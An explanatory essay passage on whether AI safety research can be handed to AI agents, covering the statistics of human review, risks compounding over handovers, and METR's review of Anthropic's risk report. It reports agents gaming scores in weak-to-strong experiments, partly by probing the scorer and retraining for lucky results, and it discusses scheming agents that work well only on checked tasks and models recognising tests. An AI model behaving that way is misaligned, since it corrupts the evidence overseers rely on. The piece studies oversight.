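That total is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes *The Economist* on a separate exercise in which AI models and a human reviewer examined 100 papers from the top five economics journals. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, compared with about 15 per paper in the audit. But they found a grave error in only one paper in ten, while the audit reports a serious problem in 69% of papers. Saez and Zucman's papers may be worse than most, or the audit's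 threshold for "serious", which depends on the third AI's grades, may be lower.

The 97% figure has the same problem. We would expect it if the two economists favoured choices that strengthened their conclusions, but also if the AI auditors looked harder for mistakes that weakened a paper's claim than for mistakes that strengthened it. Running the same audit on economists who reach opposite conclusions would help separate these explanations.

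A reader who doubts the auditors has to trust the third agent, and a reader who doubts that agent may well ask yet another AI. Checking a sample could end the dispute, but adding more agents would not. If economists whom both sides accept examined a random 20 of the 147 serious problems and confirmed them all, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the 147 were false alarms.

Running an audit like this takes much less work than answering it. At an hour per problem, the authors would need about a year of full-time work to reply to all 2,035. Kelkar expects AI review to help science when authors and reviewers cooperate, but to overwhelm it with papers and replications when they are opponents.

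### Is the person still judging?

Someone who agrees with an AI every time may be carefully checking a very reliable system, or may be approving its verdicts without reading them. Her record looks the same in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by what she does when the AI is wrong.

Let *a* be the share of the AI's verdicts that are right, *c* the share of its wrong verdicts that she corrects, and *r* the share of its right verdicts that she wrongly overrules. Her accuracy is

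*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

A person reviewing an AI's verdicts does better than the AI alone only if she corrects more wrong verdicts than she overrules right ones. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions with one adviser, people corrected about 37% of the adviser's mistakes and overruled about 16% of its right verdicts. At those rates, people improve on an AI only if it is right less than about 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would be right 82% of the time and would do better to accept all its verdicts. To improve on that AI while still correcting 37% of its mistakes, they would have to overrule fewer than 2% of its right verdicts.

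A person who judges for herself can make the outcome worse. Deferring to the AI can make her more accurate, but only until the AI starts to fail in a way that nobody is looking for.

The best evidence that a person is contributing would come from comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on work with known answers, as in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. Brodeur and colleagues' trial shows why the comparison must include the person alone, since the AI-assisted teams would have looked fine if compared only with the AI-led ones.

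If an AI is right 99% of the time, 1,000 of its verdicts will contain only about ten mistakes, too few to measure how often a human reviewer corrects them. The reviewer's group would have to plant wrong advice among the real verdicts, such as a critic's report that omits a known fault or a confident objection to something sound. The planted cases should include the kinds of fault that matter most, because a reviewer who rejects every invented bug might still never notice a missing comparison.

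Suppose the critic reports that the honesty paper needs another comparison, with a model that learned the same facts without the new method. The engineer can have someone run it and base her verdict on the result, even if she would not have thought of the comparison herself. If the critic reports no faults, she has no experiment to run, but she could still test the critic on older papers with a comparison removed, just as she could test her group's reviewers. That would at least show her how often it fails to notice that a comparison is missing.

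## Can AI safety research be handed to AI if people cannot fully check it?

AI companies hope to automate research like the honesty paper. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people and current AI agents together study whether the next generation of agents is safe. If the evidence looks good enough, the company uses the new agents to help study the generation after that. People do a smaller share of the research each time. Each round must produce an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

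The main appeal of handing safety research to AI is speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI will make AI development much faster while safety research still depends on a few slow humans. Carlsmith also argues that people needn't solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could first aim for an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which Leike called a minimum viable product for alignment. Such an AI can't be harder to build than a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), and it could then help with the rest of the problem.

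A mistake at one handover can make all the later ones unreliable. Suppose there is an independent 5% chance of approving an unsafe model at each handover. Over ten handovers, the chance of approving at least one unsafe model is about 40%, and that model would then help judge its successor.

### Why safety is so hard to check

A company can test whether a model has improved at mathematics by giving it mathematics problems, but it can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests, small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes for signs of deception inside a model. Somebody then has to judge how well the results apply to the new model in real use, which Bowkis and colleagues class as a hard-to-supervise task.

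Research can also fail openly, by finding no way to make the next model safe. People then at least know not to use that model. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that looks convincing but contains a mistake nobody finds until an unsafe model is already in use.

Developers could recover from some mistakes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. The companies could learn from these incidents because none was catastrophic. They might not be able to fix a mistake involving a model capable enough to resist correction.

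### Judging the work or the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate automated research. One is to examine the output, for example by reading a paper and rerunning its code, with or without AI help. The other is to examine the process that produced it, including how the AI behaves on tasks people can check and what happens inside it. Most evaluation combines the two. For example, an editor reads a paper but also trusts some laboratories more than others because of their record.

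The engineer can't be sure that the honesty paper includes every comparison it needs. But she could give the same agent 50 older projects where she knows which comparison matters, and count how often the agent runs it. If it does so 48 times, she has some reason to trust its work on the honesty paper, but a much weaker one if that project is harder than the old ones or if the agent recognised the old ones as a test. A scheming agent could work carefully on the projects it expects people to check and badly on the rest, so Carlsmith considers detecting scheming especially important.

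Carlsmith also doubts that AI help can make every output checkable. It seems hard, for example, to help average crowdworkers judge new research in string theory. How much this matters depends on the kind of research, which Carlsmith divides into three broad groups. (The examples in the last column are new.)

| Kind of research | What a judge asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Did the score improve? | Raising a model's score on an honesty test |
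| Normal science | Does the hypothesis fit the data? Is the maths correct? | Testing whether honesty training still works on new kinds of question |
| Conceptual research | Is the argument good, when no experiment or proof can settle it? | Deciding what would count as honesty in an AI that knows far more than its users |

People have a good record of judging the first two kinds, and much safety research is normal science. Carlsmith therefore wants AI to do much of that work first, including experiments on how to judge conceptual research, which people have a much weaker record of judging. This seems the right order, but those experiments need conceptual questions with known answers, which are scarce. Even on proposals for ordinary experiments, safety researchers in the *TASTE* study at first agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

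Other fields also need ways to evaluate research done by AI, so companies have a commercial reason to develop them. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but warns that mistakes may matter less in those fields and that the solutions could come too late for safety research. People could also let automated research run and step in only when they notice a problem, but this would leave undetected problems uncorrected.

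### Leike's more hopeful view

Leike expects people to keep up because checking research takes much less effort than producing it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, offers some support for this. The team had AI agents invent training methods, and spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with their own. They conclude that AI can already automate research whose results a program can score, and that designing good scores is becoming the bottleneck. They also hope that solving one such problem, how to train a strong model under a weaker supervisor, would help with research that no program can score.

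Bowkis and colleagues consider designing the score one of the hardest parts. If an honesty test doesn't reliably measure honesty, an agent can learn to predict the test's results without learning to predict honesty. They also doubt that training on easily checked tasks will carry over to tasks that are hard to supervise. Models have learned to write well, for example, but people can recognise good writing, so this is weak evidence about how models will do on tasks that people judge badly.

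In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. People can therefore agree about today's models and still disagree about how much the evidence from them applies to later ones. The agents' results support handing over research that can be scored reliably, but handing over the research that worries Bowkis and colleagues would need a further argument.

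### Nine agents against two researchers

The agents in Leike's team worked on weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. The small model stands in for people, and the larger one for an AI more capable than they are. Let *w* be the small model's accuracy, *g* the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *s* its accuracy with the method under test. The share of the performance gap that the method recovers is

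(*s* − *w*) / (*g* − *w*).

If *w* is 60% and *g* is 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap.

Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods on the task of choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

The contest favored the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. They also had some human help. The best results came when people gave each agent a different direction to explore, and without that the agents soon concentrated on a few similar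 ideas.

Some agents cheated by changing their answer to one question and watching whether the score rose, which let them work out the correct answer. Others trained many versions that differed only by chance and kept the one that happened to score best. On a set of coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the small model's labels. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and when the team blocked some of them, the agents found new ones.

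The methods carried over only partly to new settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second worked on mathematics but not on coding. The team then tried another of the agents' better methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. The team suspects that its way of getting the model's own opinion of each reply was too crude. That may be right, but nobody could have predicted this failure from the 78% result.

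### Ten failures and four checks

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a follow-up with stronger checks in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covered ten failures that benchmarks already measure, such as deception, telling users what they want to hear, and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to try to raise a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. The main measure was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. This was combined across benchmarks so that a method scored zero overall if the model's score on any one of them did not improve.

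| Check | What it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark hidden from the agents | A method that fits only the known benchmarks | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | A trick that works only on one small model | The improvement carried over |
| Petri, an audit in which an AI invents situations that might provoke the failure | A model that has learned only the format of the benchmarks | The trained model did better in almost every comparison |
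| Three tests of general ability | Safety gained by making the model less useful | The reported methods passed |

The Petri result is the cleanest evidence, because the team had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. But Claude models did nearly every job. One invented the methods, another checked the code for cheating, and a third ran and scored the Petri audit. If Claude models all fail to recognize some kind of deception, a method could pass all of these checks without removing it.

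The fixes seem likely to have reduced the models' abilities somewhat, although Anthropic's summary of the experiment states that they did not. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, because the check could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the training had no effect, scores should have risen about as often as they fell, so the ten falls together are much harder to dismiss. Some of the methods used the same starting model, so the falls are not fully independent.

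The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. The best human proposal came much closer, and Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over it at 20%. The safety researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

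An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

In a further experiment, closer to the plan itself, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had already had some alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the 65% comes from a Petri audit that Sonnet had been choosing its data to do well on. The team did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

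Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks, rather than fallible people, measure whether a fix works. But people chose the benchmarks, and AI judges scored some of them. Agents also have no score to improve if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. In Carlsmith's terms, this is still mostly "number-go-up" research, although the audit and the larger models are checks on whether a better score reflects the improvement people want.

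### When ten studies share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment based on many studies could be badly wrong even if each study were sound within its stated uncertainty. Their example is ten papers that all suggest that an AI is safe but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose each study gives a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the new model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. Before seeing the studies, we think the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. All ten studies then turn out favourable. If they are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is safe, so the odds reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The risk that the model is unsafe is 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

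Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, each study has a 0.8 probability of being favourable whether or not the model is safe. Compared with a safe model, an unsafe one is then about a tenth as likely to get ten favourable results:

0.1 + 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101.

The risk is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%. That is more than 90 times the first estimate, from exactly the same results.

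| Favourable studies | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a false shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

After ten favourable studies, ten more of the same kind would barely reduce the risk that the model is unsafe. A single favourable study of the same strength that doesn't rely on the theory would cut that risk from 9.2% to 4.8%. The ten good results also raise the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 18%, because an unsafe model would hardly ever pass all ten studies if the theory were true.

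The final risk depends almost entirely on the invented 10% chance that the theory is false. If that chance were 1%, the risk would be about 1.1%. So even if people checked all ten studies perfectly, they would still have to guess how likely the theory is to be false.

The honesty paper could cause this problem. If nine other groups use its test of factual questions, all ten papers may report extra knowledge as honesty. A reviewer could notice the shared test, but other connections are harder to find. AI agents trained the same way may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers may share biases. Three studies can even be linked as a group when no two of them are linked. For example, if we toss two fair coins and record whether they match, knowing one of the three results doesn't help us guess either of the others, but knowing any two lets us work out the third.

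The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at the same time.

Reading fewer studies makes the connections easier to follow, but if an agent chooses which ones to read, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead run a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would test them by trying to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. That would make the research easier to read, but the new studies would do well on this test by preserving the original conclusions, including any that rest on a shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether agents can predict groups of connected events whose outcomes people will eventually learn, which seems more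 promising. Debate and similar methods don't yet solve the problem, because they have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies already have to combine evidence like this. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. In each of these, Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if each could be wrong without the others being wrong. But Anthropic also says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which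 would weaken the evidence from current tests and probably some of the evidence from earlier models.

Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also included Claude's review of the assessment, but a model from the family being assessed is hardly an independent judge.

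METR provided an outside check in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

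The two verdicts match, but METR's reason for its verdict will not last. If models are safe because they can't do much damage, the argument for their safety weakens as they become more capable, and the plan to automate safety research depends on making them more capable.

METR's doubt about detection also limits how much we can learn from a low rating. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's methods would give a low rating to 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. If a model had a 50% chance of being dangerous before the rating, a low rating would reduce that only to 46%. METR did not estimate these rates.

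The review was not fully independent of Anthropic's own work. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions. Reviewers who have only a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but they are likely to miss problems the company has missed. For example, the same blog post mentions that Anthropic had only recently disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous material. A reviewer who read only the company's account from those months could not have found the gap.

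METR's reviews of a different section, on the risks of AI automating research, are also mixed. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. In November, with access to extensive non-public data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Greater access may have helped METR reach that view, though a comparison across different sections can't establish this.

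Someone also has to check METR. Cotra, who works there, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. This can be hard. In the October review, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other scientists can't see those examples, so they have to take METR's word on that point.
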